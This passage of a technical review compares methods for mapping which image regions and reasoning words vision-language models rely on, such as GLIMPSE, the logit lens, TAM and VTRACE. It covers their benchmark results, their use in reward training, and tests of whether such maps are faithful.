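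Chen and colleagues also justify multiplying attention by its gradient. To a first approximation, the sum of these products equals the drop in the output if all attention weights fell to zero, which they argue happens when the image is pure noise. The argument is loose, since softmax makes each position's attention weights add up to one for any image, so they cannot all be zero. Removing the negative products also breaks the equality.

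The method needs a forward and a backward pass for each word, and it has to store every attention matrix. For a sequence of 700 tokens, the matrices from LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers of 32 heads contain about 500 million attention weights, which take up 1 GB at 16 bits each. The gradients take up another 1 GB. Quadrupling the number of tokens would multiply the memory needed by sixteen.

### Depth and whole answers: GLIMPSE

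Chefer and colleagues developed their rule on much shallower models than today's. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-VL 32B with VQA-HAT, a set of image questions with human attention maps. Two measures compare the model's map with the human one. NSS is the average score of the model's map at the places people attended to most, in standard deviations above that map's mean. The other is the rank correlation between the two maps.

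| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged across layers | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

The gradient-weighted rule matched people worse than raw attention did when it ran through all layers, but better when it used only the last 12. Shen attributes this to noise that builds up from the early layers. VaLSe also propagates through every layer without weighting them by depth, though LLaVA-1.5 has half as many layers as Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

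GLIMPSE starts from the same products of attention and positive gradient but weights the heads and layers. A head counts for more if its attention falls where the gradients are high. The weight of layer *l* is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{g_l\, s_l}{\sum_k g_k\, s_k}, \qquad s_l \propto e^{\lambda_d (l+1)}$$

where $g_l$ is the total size of the layer's gradients and $s_l$ grows with depth. At Shen's best setting, $\lambda_d$ = 0.2, each layer's depth factor is 1.22 times that of the layer below, so the last ten of the model's 64 layers receive about 86% of the total before the gradients come in. When Shen removed the depth factor, NSS fell to −0.210, about the same as for Chefer and colleagues' rule on all layers. GLIMPSE therefore owes much of its success to a built-in preference for late layers. Leaving out the first 40% of the layers altogether barely changed its score (1.011).

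GLIMPSE also combines the maps of single words into one map for the whole answer. Each word's weight is proportional to the probability the model gave it times its average relevance to the words of the question. The other methods in the table used a plain average over words, which explains part of GLIMPSE's lead, but GLIMPSE still had an NSS of 0.780 without either factor. The weighting can make errors harder to find. If the model wrote "knife" with low confidence, the word would contribute little to the combined map, and a researcher would have to check the map for that word. The method needs one backward pass per generated token.

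A model may also answer correctly using evidence that people ignore. In Shen's example of a clay tennis court, people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the surface and the lines.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention maps often have bright spots on empty wall or sky. Many of these are attention sinks, token positions that receive high attention whatever their content. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information for that head. Attention sinks often occur at the same positions as massive activations, where a few components of a hidden state are far larger than the rest regardless of the input.

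Vision encoders similarly give some background patches unusually long vectors. These patches, known as register tokens, may store information about the image as a whole. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* tested how much LLaVA-1.5 depends on them to identify an object. Replacing the register tokens, about three per image, with an average visual token removed the object from 5% of the descriptions that had named it. Replacing the roughly 13 tokens on the object itself removed it from 33%. A map that is brightest on register tokens would therefore show the object in the wrong place.

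These spots also make relevant regions harder to see. If one wall patch scores 0.9 and the spoon handle 0.3, the wall looks bright and the spoon faint in a heat map scaled to the maximum. Gradient weighting should help where a sink has little effect on the word, but Chen and colleagues still found such artifacts in their maps.

VaLSe removes these artifacts by comparing the map with a second one, computed for a special token without meaning, such as the marker that ends a text. No part of the photograph should matter much for this token, so high scores in its map probably come from the artifacts. If the same wall patch scores 0.8 there and the spoon handle 0.02, VaLSe suppresses the wall patch in the map for "knife" and leaves the spoon handle unchanged. In the demonstration software, the user can set either the number of positions to suppress or the share of the total relevance that they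 should cover. If many positions are suppressed, a Gaussian filter smooths the result.

This works only if the artifacts stay in the same positions for both tokens. It would also erase real evidence if an object lay on a sink. A wrong cutoff could leave some artifacts or remove part of the object.

### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also produce a map without attention weights. The simplest method takes the gradient of the word's score with respect to each pixel or visual token, but this fails once the score levels off. Suppose the photograph fades in from a blank image, and the probability of "oranges" climbs from 0.02 to 0.60 by the halfway point and then stays there. The gradient at the full photograph is zero, so the map is empty even though the model used the oranges.

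*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along the whole path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows, so in the example they total 0.58. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the method is slower than a single gradient but needs much less computation than EAGLE.

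The result depends on the baseline, and choosing between black, blur and average colour raises the same difficulties as for the log-likelihood ratio. The method also doesn't describe interactions. If two patches raise the score only when both are present, so that *f* is the product of their values, each receives half the credit, and the map doesn't show that neither patch raises the score alone.

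*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* used integrated gradients as a baseline in its replacement experiments. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 whether an object was in the image, computed the scores for "Yes" in 50 steps, and replaced the highest-scoring visual tokens. Replacing 40 of them made the model fail on 49% of the descriptions, 36% of the yes/no questions and 50% of the open questions it had got right before. Replacing the object's own tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 per image, made it fail on 72%, 51% and 87%. Replacing 40 random tokens made it fail on at most 2.4% in any of the three tasks.

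Integrated gradients therefore found useful tokens but missed some that mattered more. However, the comparison favours the object's own tokens. The researchers kept only images in which LLaVA could no longer identify the object after they covered it with noise, so they already knew the answer depended on that area.

### Reading words from visual tokens: the logit lens

The logit lens uses hidden states directly. It takes the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies only to the last position's final hidden state, and applies it to other positions and layers. For visual token *i* at layer *l*, the score of vocabulary word *k* is

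$$a_i = \big(W_U\, h_{l,i}\big)_k$$

A researcher can look up the highest-scoring word at each patch, or choose one word, such as "knife", and plot its score across all patches. Either method requires only one forward pass and no gradients. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a simpler related method, EmbeddingLens, which compares each visual token with the model's input word embeddings.

It is surprising that this works, because LLaVA's training never required visual tokens to predict words. In 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large object, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that an average of 23.7% of the patches on the object gave its correct name as the top word in LLaVA. For Qwen2-VL 2B the figure was 6.5%. Both figures use the best layer for each image, on average layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA and 25 of 29 in Qwen2-VL. They understate how many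 patches have a sensible reading, because some readings are more specific than the object's name. For example, patches on a patterned sweater gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond", and "cross".

A high score doesn't show that the model used the patch. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the causal mask keeps the visual tokens from attending to the question, so their readings depend only on the image. The map for "knife" is the same whether the model writes "knife", writes "cup" or answers a question about the wall. In the sweater study, some background patches gave numbers that seemed to be counts of the objects in the picture. When the researchers replaced those tokens, the model's description stayed the same.

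Other experiments found evidence in the visual tokens that the model failed to use. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) tested three models on images altered to conflict with what the models would expect. The altered details survived in the last layer's image tokens, and pictures reconstructed from those tokens kept the objects' positions and shapes, yet the models didn't rely on the altered details in their answers. *VisLens* (2026) used a tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens with an added translation step that makes early layers readable. In one example, a model asked about the colour of a person's pants replied that there was no person, although the lens decoded the visual tokens in that area as "pants", "trousers" and "black".

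A low score doesn't prove that visual information is absent either. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to layers 26 to 28 of a model and found that many patches decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that the hidden states shared with text in general, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The hidden states had contained the visual information, but a stronger signal related to grammar had masked it.

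### Token Activation Map

The logit lens often gives related words similar maps. In one caption shown by Li and colleagues, the map for "fork" is also bright on the plate, which the caption mentioned earlier. Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), subtracts from each word's map what it has in common with the maps of earlier words.

TAM first makes a logit-lens map for every word in the prompt and the answer so far, and keeps the positive scores. It then averages the earlier words' maps into an interference map *E*, giving more weight to words more closely related to the target. To measure this relation, it applies the logit lens to the text positions and reads the target word's score at each one. Earlier copies of the target word get a weight of zero. Finally, TAM chooses the scale *s* that best fits the interference map to the target's map *A*, and subtracts:

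$$s = \arg\min_s \lVert A - sE \rVert^2, \qquad A' = (A - sE)^{+}$$

Suppose the scores for "knife" over the bowl, the spoon and the wall are (2, 3, 0), and the interference map, mostly from "bowl" and "oranges", is (2, 1, 0). The best scale for the interference map is (2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 1.4. Subtracting the scaled map from the scores gives (−0.8, 1.6, 0), and setting the negative score to zero leaves only the spoon.

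TAM then reduces isolated bright spots with a filter that sorts the nine scores in each 3 × 3 block and averages them, giving the middle ranks the most weight. TAM needs no gradients or attention weights. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) has since used it to study descriptions of art.

In the usual setup, where the image comes before the text, the earlier words can't have caused the overlap, even though Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference". The causal mask prevents "plate" from changing any visual token, so the raw map for "fork" would look the same without it. The maps probably overlap because the two words' unembedding vectors respond to some of the same visual features. TAM removes that shared response whether or not the model relied on it.

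Subtraction can therefore remove real evidence. The oranges lie in the bowl, so "bowl" and "oranges" should have high scores on many of the same patches. In the extreme case where the map for "oranges" is (3, 0, 0) and the interference map is (2, 0, 0), the best scale is 1.5 and subtraction leaves (0, 0, 0).

Li and colleagues scored the maps with three measures. Obj-IoU is the overlap between the highlighted area for an object word and the object's outline, divided by their combined area. Func-IoU applies to function words, such as "is" and "the", and is the share of the image that stays below a brightness threshold taken from the nouns' maps. F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the two. These measures assume that function words don't depend on the image. Shen disagrees, arguing that such words are often decisive for what comes next and can have clear, meaningful maps. If so, a blank map for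 "the" might be wrong even though it scores well.

### Evidence recomposition and context residualization

The patch grid also affects a logit-lens map. If the spoon handle crosses the border between two patches, the evidence for it may appear on one side, on both or as scattered fragments. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this effect by running the model on the photograph at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, so that the grid divides the scene differently each time. The method makes a map for the same word at each size, scales the maps to the same range and averages them. Averaging dims fragments that appear at only one size and keeps recurring areas bright.

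The second step, context residualization, subtracts the earlier words' maps with a fitted scale, as TAM does, but it chooses the weights in the opposite way. It compares the 50 likeliest next words at each earlier position with the 50 likeliest at the target's position. The similarity $r_j$ of the two ranked lists counts agreement near the top most heavily, and the weight of earlier word *j* is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1 - r_j}{\sum_k (1 - r_k)}$$

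An earlier word thus gets more weight when its predictions are less similar to the target's. Liang and colleagues reason that subtracting the maps of unrelated words is safer because those maps are less likely to contain evidence for the target.

On Qwen2-VL 2B and COCO captions, the methods scored as follows, in percent:

| Method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
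| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |
| Plain logit lens | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Recomposition and residualization | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

Attention and rollout have high Func-IoU because their maps are nearly blank for every word, including objects. Liang and colleagues' gain over TAM also comes mostly from function words. On a single image size, their subtraction raised Func-IoU to 91.43%, but Obj-IoU was 27.07%, slightly below TAM's. Object localization improved only when they combined the three sizes. Li and colleagues got an Obj-IoU of 27.84% even when they averaged the earlier maps without weighting them by relatedness. How a method weights the earlier words therefore seems to matter little for finding objects.

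The new subtraction also removes evidence. For object words, it removed 58% of the map's total score inside the object's outline and 83% of the score outside, so the object stands out more despite losing over half its signal. Averaging over sizes has a different drawback, since two of the three maps come from resized photographs that the model didn't use when it wrote the answer.

The method needs only modestly more computation than TAM, taking 1.93 seconds per sample compared with 1.61, because the two additional images each need just a forward pass and no new text. Liang and colleagues also report better deletion and insertion results than TAM's.

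### When visual tokens lose their place

All these methods score visual tokens and then map the scores onto the image. This mapping is simple with LLaVA's connector because each token comes from one image patch.

A connector that merges neighbouring patches makes the map coarser. In Gemma 3, each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a thin spoon handle would share its token with a good deal of counter. The map could show roughly where the evidence lies, but it couldn't separate the handle from the counter.

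A Q-former, a connector with a fixed set of learned query vectors, causes a more serious problem. Each query collects information from the whole image through attention, so the output tokens don't correspond to positions in the image, and arranging them in a grid gives a meaningless picture. Chefer and colleagues' rules also cover attention between two separate sequences, so a researcher could in principle carry the scores back through the connector to the patches. But the result will be blurred if each query draws on most of the image.

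VaLSe's maps were less clear on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. According to Chen and colleagues, both models use a Q-former followed by an operation that packs several tokens into one, and Qwen2-VL takes features at several scales. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* also describes Qwen2-VL as having a cross-attention connector.

The localization results make this doubtful for Qwen2-VL. With TAM, Qwen2-VL 2B had an Obj-IoU of 27.4% on COCO captions, almost the same as the 27.7% that Liang and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Such a score would be hard to explain if every token were a blend of the whole image. The result fits better with a connector that merges small blocks of neighbouring features, as the Qwen Team describes for the later Qwen3-VL. In that case, Qwen2-VL's maps would lose detail but keep their layout, and VaLSe's weaker maps would need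 another explanation, such as noise from propagating through attention.

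## Tracing image evidence through a written chain of reasoning

Many recent vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a user asks whether the kitchen photograph shows a knife, and the model writes "A shiny handle lies beside the bowl" before answering "Yes". The answer may depend mostly on the words "shiny" and "handle", which in turn depended on the image patches over the spoon. A map that counts only direct links from patches to "Yes" would be almost blank, and a researcher might wrongly blame the language prior for the answer.

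In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, on questions that require finding several facts in a long document. They used AttnLRP, which passes an answer's score backwards through the layers. The reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. They also ranked the input tokens by score. The top 10% contained 26% of the tokens known to matter when the model answered directly, and less than 10% of them when it reasoned first.

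Hiding image regions doesn't fully solve the problem. Teacher forcing keeps the word "handle" in the text after a researcher blurs the spoon, so "Yes" may retain most of its probability.

### Mapping one step at a time

Researchers can instead make a separate map for each reasoning step. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, do this while the model is still writing. Their method, vStream, estimates how much the log-probability of a step would fall if the model couldn't attend to a given image region. It averages each head's attention from the step to the region, then combines these averages using one learned weight per head. Kang and colleagues fitted the weights on 2,000 examples for which they had measured the effects of masking.

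On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, vStream scored 0.72 at predicting the effects of masking, compared with 0.40 for raw attention and 0.31 for random numbers. AttnLRP did about as well (0.71) but took 2.6 seconds per ten tokens, compared with vStream's 0.024. However, Kang and colleagues took training examples only from responses with correct final answers, so the weights may be less reliable for the errors that matter here. Separate maps also don't show which steps the answer depended on.

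### FlashTrace and FlowTracer

FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, works backwards in two passes. The first scores every earlier token by its contribution to the answer. The second scores tokens by their contribution to the reasoning words, weighting each reasoning word by its score from the first pass. If the reasoning received 90% of the credit in the first pass and the spoon receives 30% in the second, the spoon gains 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

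FlashTrace adds the target words' vectors together, so it needs only one pass to trace a whole span. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest other method took over 38 minutes. Combining the vectors makes the tracing somewhat less accurate. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace had a deletion score of 0.128 (lower is better) and took 0.72 seconds. Tracing every word separately gave a score of 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds.

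*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as a network that carries flow from the question to the answer. Its method, FlowTracer, discards routes that never reach the answer and rescales each token's outgoing links to add up to one. It then sends one unit of flow from the question and records how much passes through each token. On school mathematics problems, blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed the model's answer 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a random 20%.

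Both methods were designed for text, and the clearest evidence for tracing step by step comes from text. *Tokengeist* (2026) used conversations with AI agents where the true source of each answer is known. On one dataset, tracing back through the intermediate turns raised the share of sources found from 18% to 87%. Even a scorer that only compared the meanings of texts improved from 39.8% to 76.5%, so following the chain helped, whichever method scored the individual links.

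### VTRACE: adding up every path

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to images with VTRACE, which adds up all the paths from an image patch to the answer, whereas FlashTrace follows a limited number of steps.

It first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one. At every layer, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to the hidden state of token *j*. The part that comes from token *i* through head *h* is the attention weight $\alpha_{ji}^{h}$ times a vector $f_i^{h}$. All image tokens may have much of this vector in common, which says little about any one patch. VTRACE therefore subtracts the average vector of the image tokens from each image token, and the average of the prompt's text tokens from each of those. With $\tilde f$ for the result, the link from *i* to *j* is

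$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{l,h}\,\langle \tilde f_i^{\,l,h}, \Delta_j^{l}\rangle\Big]^+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{l}\rVert}$$

The inner product is large when the contribution points in the same direction as the whole update. The formula sets negative values to zero and averages over the *L* layers.

VTRACE then divides all links by the largest one, which gives $\hat W$, and sums over paths of every length:

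$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\hat W^{T-1} = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and γ is a weight applied once per link. Tokens feed only into later tokens, so no path can loop and the sum ends. A single matrix inversion therefore gives the exact total.

In the kitchen example, suppose the spoon patch has a link of 0.4 to each of the words "shiny" and "handle", each word has a link of 0.5 to "Yes", and the patch has a direct link of 0.05 to "Yes". With the default γ = 1, the total is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45, nine times the direct link. With γ = 0.5, the direct link contributes 0.025 and the two longer paths together contribute 0.1, so the total is 0.125.

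The sum isn't limited to a fixed total, unlike FlowTracer's flow. A third reasoning word with the same links would raise the spoon's total to 0.65, so a patch can gain credit because the model repeats itself. Multiplying links also doesn't check that the same information passes through every link. The wall would still get credit if "Handle" drew on it for the spoon's position but "Yes" drew only on the meaning of "Handle."

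VTRACE scores a token by multiplying the token's total contribution to the chosen output by one plus the total contribution it receives from earlier tokens. The score therefore counts paths that pass through the token as well as those that start there. If the spoon patch receives nothing from earlier tokens, its score remains 0.45.

### Putting patches and words on one scale

These scores still tend to favour text. VTRACE corrects this by measuring how far the log-probability of the whole response falls when padding replaces the image ($D_I$), the prompt text ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). It divides the joint effect with Shapley values, which average a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. With two players, the image's share is

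$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\big)$$

and the text's share $\phi_T$ has the same form with the roles exchanged. If the three drops are 2, 5 and 9, the image gets 3 and the text 6. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that their total is half the text's total. If the totals were 1 and 8, the factor would be 4. The order of the patches among themselves doesn't change.

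### What the extra paths reveal

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the evidence for an answer is an officer's cap, which the reasoning refers to with words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when they used only direct links, 51st when they followed only the strongest path and 2nd when they summed all paths. In a wider analysis, the image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer with direct links, 6.2% with paths of up to eight links and 8.5% with all paths.

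A larger share isn't necessarily more accurate, so Yuan and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests. They used Qwen3-VL-8B to compare VTRACE with seven other methods, including FlashTrace, FlowTracer, AttnLRP and attention rollout. The table gives VTRACE's score first, then the best score among the other methods in brackets.

| Benchmark | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
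|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.600 (0.563) | 0.352 (0.384) | 0.581 (0.554) | 0.180 (0.204) |
| MathVista | 0.662 (0.600) | 0.311 (0.354) | 0.647 (0.574) | 0.178 (0.241) |
| MMMU | 0.665 (0.627) | 0.379 (0.417) | 0.660 (0.629) | 0.159 (0.178) |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 (0.604) | 0.378 (0.413) | 0.619 (0.584) | 0.181 (0.212) |
| MathVerse | 0.684 (0.644) | 0.296 (0.341) | 0.606 (0.568) | 0.187 (0.241) |
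| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 (0.531) | 0.309 (0.324) | 0.571 (0.530) | 0.207 (0.255) |

VTRACE came first in every column, and most of its advantage came from the longer paths. Without them, average insertion fell from 0.631 to 0.578 for images alone and from 0.610 to 0.470 for images and text together. Removing the rescaling lowered the image-and-text score only to 0.602. VTRACE occasionally lost on other models. With InternVL3.5 8B on VisualPuzzles, for example, rollout scored 0.622 on image-only insertion and VTRACE scored 0.617.

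The tests measure the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. A patch that affects "handle" therefore affects the score even if "handle" had no influence on "Yes". The tests also keep the response fixed, although the model might have written different reasoning if the spoon had been blurred. The results show that VTRACE ranks the evidence for a written response well, but they give weaker support for the claim that it finds what decided the final answer.

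VTRACE is also fast, taking a median of 0.26 seconds for a full response. According to Yuan and colleagues, its main weakness is in handling visual evidence that the reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. In a photograph of a snooker player, it highlighted the relevant balls but also the player and the edge of the table, and it matched the measured effects of blurring less well than AttnLRP did.

### Using attribution to weight training

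Attribution can also guide training. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients to select the parts of a text model's reasoning that are worth imitating. Dong et al. and Yuan et al. use attribution in reinforcement learning. Both start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Standard GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, even though some tokens matter more to the answer than others.

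Dong and colleagues gave the 40% of tokens with the most flow a weight of 1.5 and left the rest at 1. With Qwen3-8B-Base and short responses, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 39.4% with plain GRPO, 39.6% with extra weight on random tokens and 43.4% with FlowTracer. It was 37.8% with extra weight on the 40% of tokens with the least flow. The size of the weight also mattered. On the 4B model, raising it from 1.5 to 2 reduced accuracy from 39.4% to 33.3%, below the 37.1% for plain GRPO.

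Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with VTRACE's scores, using the same settings of 40% and 1.5. The model's average over eight visual benchmarks was 60.19 before training, 63.99 after plain GRPO and 65.27 with VTRACE. Scores rose most on MMMU (61.89 to 65.00) and MathVision (43.75 to 46.71). On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination and visual illusions, the gain over plain GRPO was only 0.52 points, and scores on MathVista and MMMU-Pro fell slightly.

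Plain GRPO was the only control, so the experiment can't separate the effect of VTRACE's choice of tokens from the effect of giving some tokens more weight. It also doesn't show that the model used the image more. In Dong and colleagues' work, most of the gain came from punctuation and similar separators. Weighting only those raised the 4B model's accuracy from 37.1% to 38.8%, while weighting only content words raised it to 37.6%.

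### Rewarding maps that match a box

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) base the reward on the map itself. They compute what attention carries from each visual token at each layer, then apply the unembedding matrix to get the patch's direct contribution to a word's logit. To trace an answer through the reasoning, they multiply two attention matrices, one from image to reasoning and one from reasoning to answer. This counts only paths through exactly one reasoning word. In the kitchen example, it would keep the 0.4 from "shiny" and "handle" and drop the direct 0.05.

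The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box marking the region needed for the answer:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{sum of scores inside the box}}{\text{sum of scores over the whole image}}$$

Gong and colleagues add it to rewards for a correct answer and the right format. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 272,881 written examples of reasoning, then ran GRPO on 8,080 questions with boxes. For the 7B model, the results included:

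| Version | Average of nine benchmarks | POPE (F1) | SalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 68.6 | 88.1 | 63.7 |
| No map reward | 67.1 | 87.3 | 56.5 |
| Map reward only | 68.0 | 87.9 | 61.5 |
| All three, with a plain attention map | 67.8 | 88.3 | 60.3 |

The map reward added 1.5 points to the average, more than half of which came from SalBench, a test of spotting the odd one out. The version trained on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, also beat the version without the map reward. So the boxes seem to provide a useful signal. But the gain on POPE was only 0.8 points, and a plain attention map did slightly better there. Boxes are also hard to apply to object hallucination, since an absent object has no location to mark.

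After training, the brightest point of the map fell inside the box for 38.6% of test questions, up from 24.5% for the original model. Training without the map reward raised this to 32.6%. Twelve volunteers rated the new maps 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6. Neither result shows that the reasoning is better grounded. A model could increase its reward by moving attention into the box without relying more on what is there, or by writing less about the surroundings.

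Adding noise to the image is a more direct test. With mild noise on the foreground, accuracy fell by 10.0 points for the original model and 16.4 for the trained one, so the trained model relied more on that area. Strong background noise lowered both models' accuracy by 15.4 points, so the figures don't support Gong and colleagues' statement that background noise hurt the trained model less. They didn't report the noise test for the version trained without the map reward, so the greater reliance on the foreground may have come from the rest of the training.

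## Testing whether a map shows what the model used

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. They argued that faithfulness is the only one of the two qualities that researchers can evaluate without human judgement.

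Suppose the model wrote "knife" because of the spoon handle. A faithful map highlights the handle, even though a person looking for a knife would call it a bad map. A map that covers the oranges is unfaithful if the model relied on the bowl's rim.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharp maps, in which attention is concentrated, go with correct answers in three families of models. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation was 0.001. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models' answers did depend on those patches. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence in their deep layers but still answer wrongly.

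It makes sense to start with tests that can rule out a map without judging whether it looks right, and to compare maps with human annotations later.

### Comparison with a random ranking

The first check is whether the map beats a random ranking of the same regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the regions that its model attended to most, and accuracy on a visual question benchmark fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. Without that control, a reader couldn't tell how much of the drop came from simply masking part of the image.

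A fair control also has a shape similar to the region the map selects. Scattered random patches leave most of each object visible, while a map's top patches often lie together and can hide a whole object. Moving the selected region elsewhere in the image is a stricter control. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this with boxes radiologists had drawn on 637 chest X-rays. For MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, attention had a coverage score of 0.037 in the correct boxes, 0.042 in shifted boxes and 0.052 in random boxes far away.

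A map that always marks the centre of the image can be a harder control to beat than chance, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) use this control for their maps of video classifiers in *READ*. In *AnswerMap* (2026), on descriptions of objects in photographs, the average location of Qwen3-VL-4B's attention fell inside the right box 40.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a random point and 40.5% for the centre of the image.

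Another word's map can also serve as a control. When Li and colleagues replaced TAM's map for an object word with the map for a random earlier word, overlap with the object fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of the original figure, so TAM's maps are specific to the word. A map that beats any of these controls contains some information, but that information may be more about the photograph than about the model.

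### Randomising the weights

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. A researcher replaces the model's weights with random values and makes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned, and may only trace edges in the photograph. In a companion test, the researcher trains a model on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of one trained on the correct labels. Two methods for image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the weight test. Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

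Researchers usually randomise a model's layers from the output downwards and compare maps at each step. *FedXCrop* (2026) did this on 40 images for a model that classifies crop diseases. After its classifier and last feature block were randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.37 for Grad-CAM but 0.81 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were randomised too. Yet SmoothGrad's maps pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's.

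The result of a randomisation test depends on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a classifier's built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, about chance level. Smooth maps with only positive scores can have high cosine similarity even when their peaks differ. For example, the cosine similarity of (5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5) is 0.988. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that some structure from the input, and the scale of the activations, survive randomisation from the top down, so high similarity isn't conclusive evidence of failure.

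These examples come from image classifiers. Neither Shen's GLIMPSE paper nor the VaLSe paper reports a weight randomisation test. To run one on a vision-language model, a researcher could randomise the language model layer by layer, feed in the same caption by teacher forcing, and remake the map for "knife". The vision encoder would also need randomising, because its register tokens could otherwise keep their unusually long vectors and produce the same bright spots in both maps. The shuffled-label test would require training a vision-language model on mismatched captions, which takes far more compute.

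### Deletion and insertion at small budgets

A map that passes can then be tested with deletion and insertion curves. The early part of each curve is the most useful, because it isolates the regions that the map ranks highest and leaves more of the photograph intact. Shen therefore stopped at 5%, 15% and 30% of the patches when testing GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL 32B. The scores use the average log-likelihood of the model's own response, scaled so that the original image scores 1 and a blurred one scores 0. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion.

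| Method | Deletion, 5% | Insertion, 5% | Deletion, 15% | Insertion, 15% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.081 | 0.813 | 0.115 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.975 | −0.089 | 0.945 | 0.032 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.027 | 0.872 | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule, all layers | 0.979 | 0.078 | 0.943 | 0.120 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
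| Chefer and colleagues' rule, last 12 layers | 0.937 | −0.005 | 0.802 | 0.170 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.276 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | 0.852 | 0.149 | 0.707 | 0.344 | 0.589 | 0.502 |

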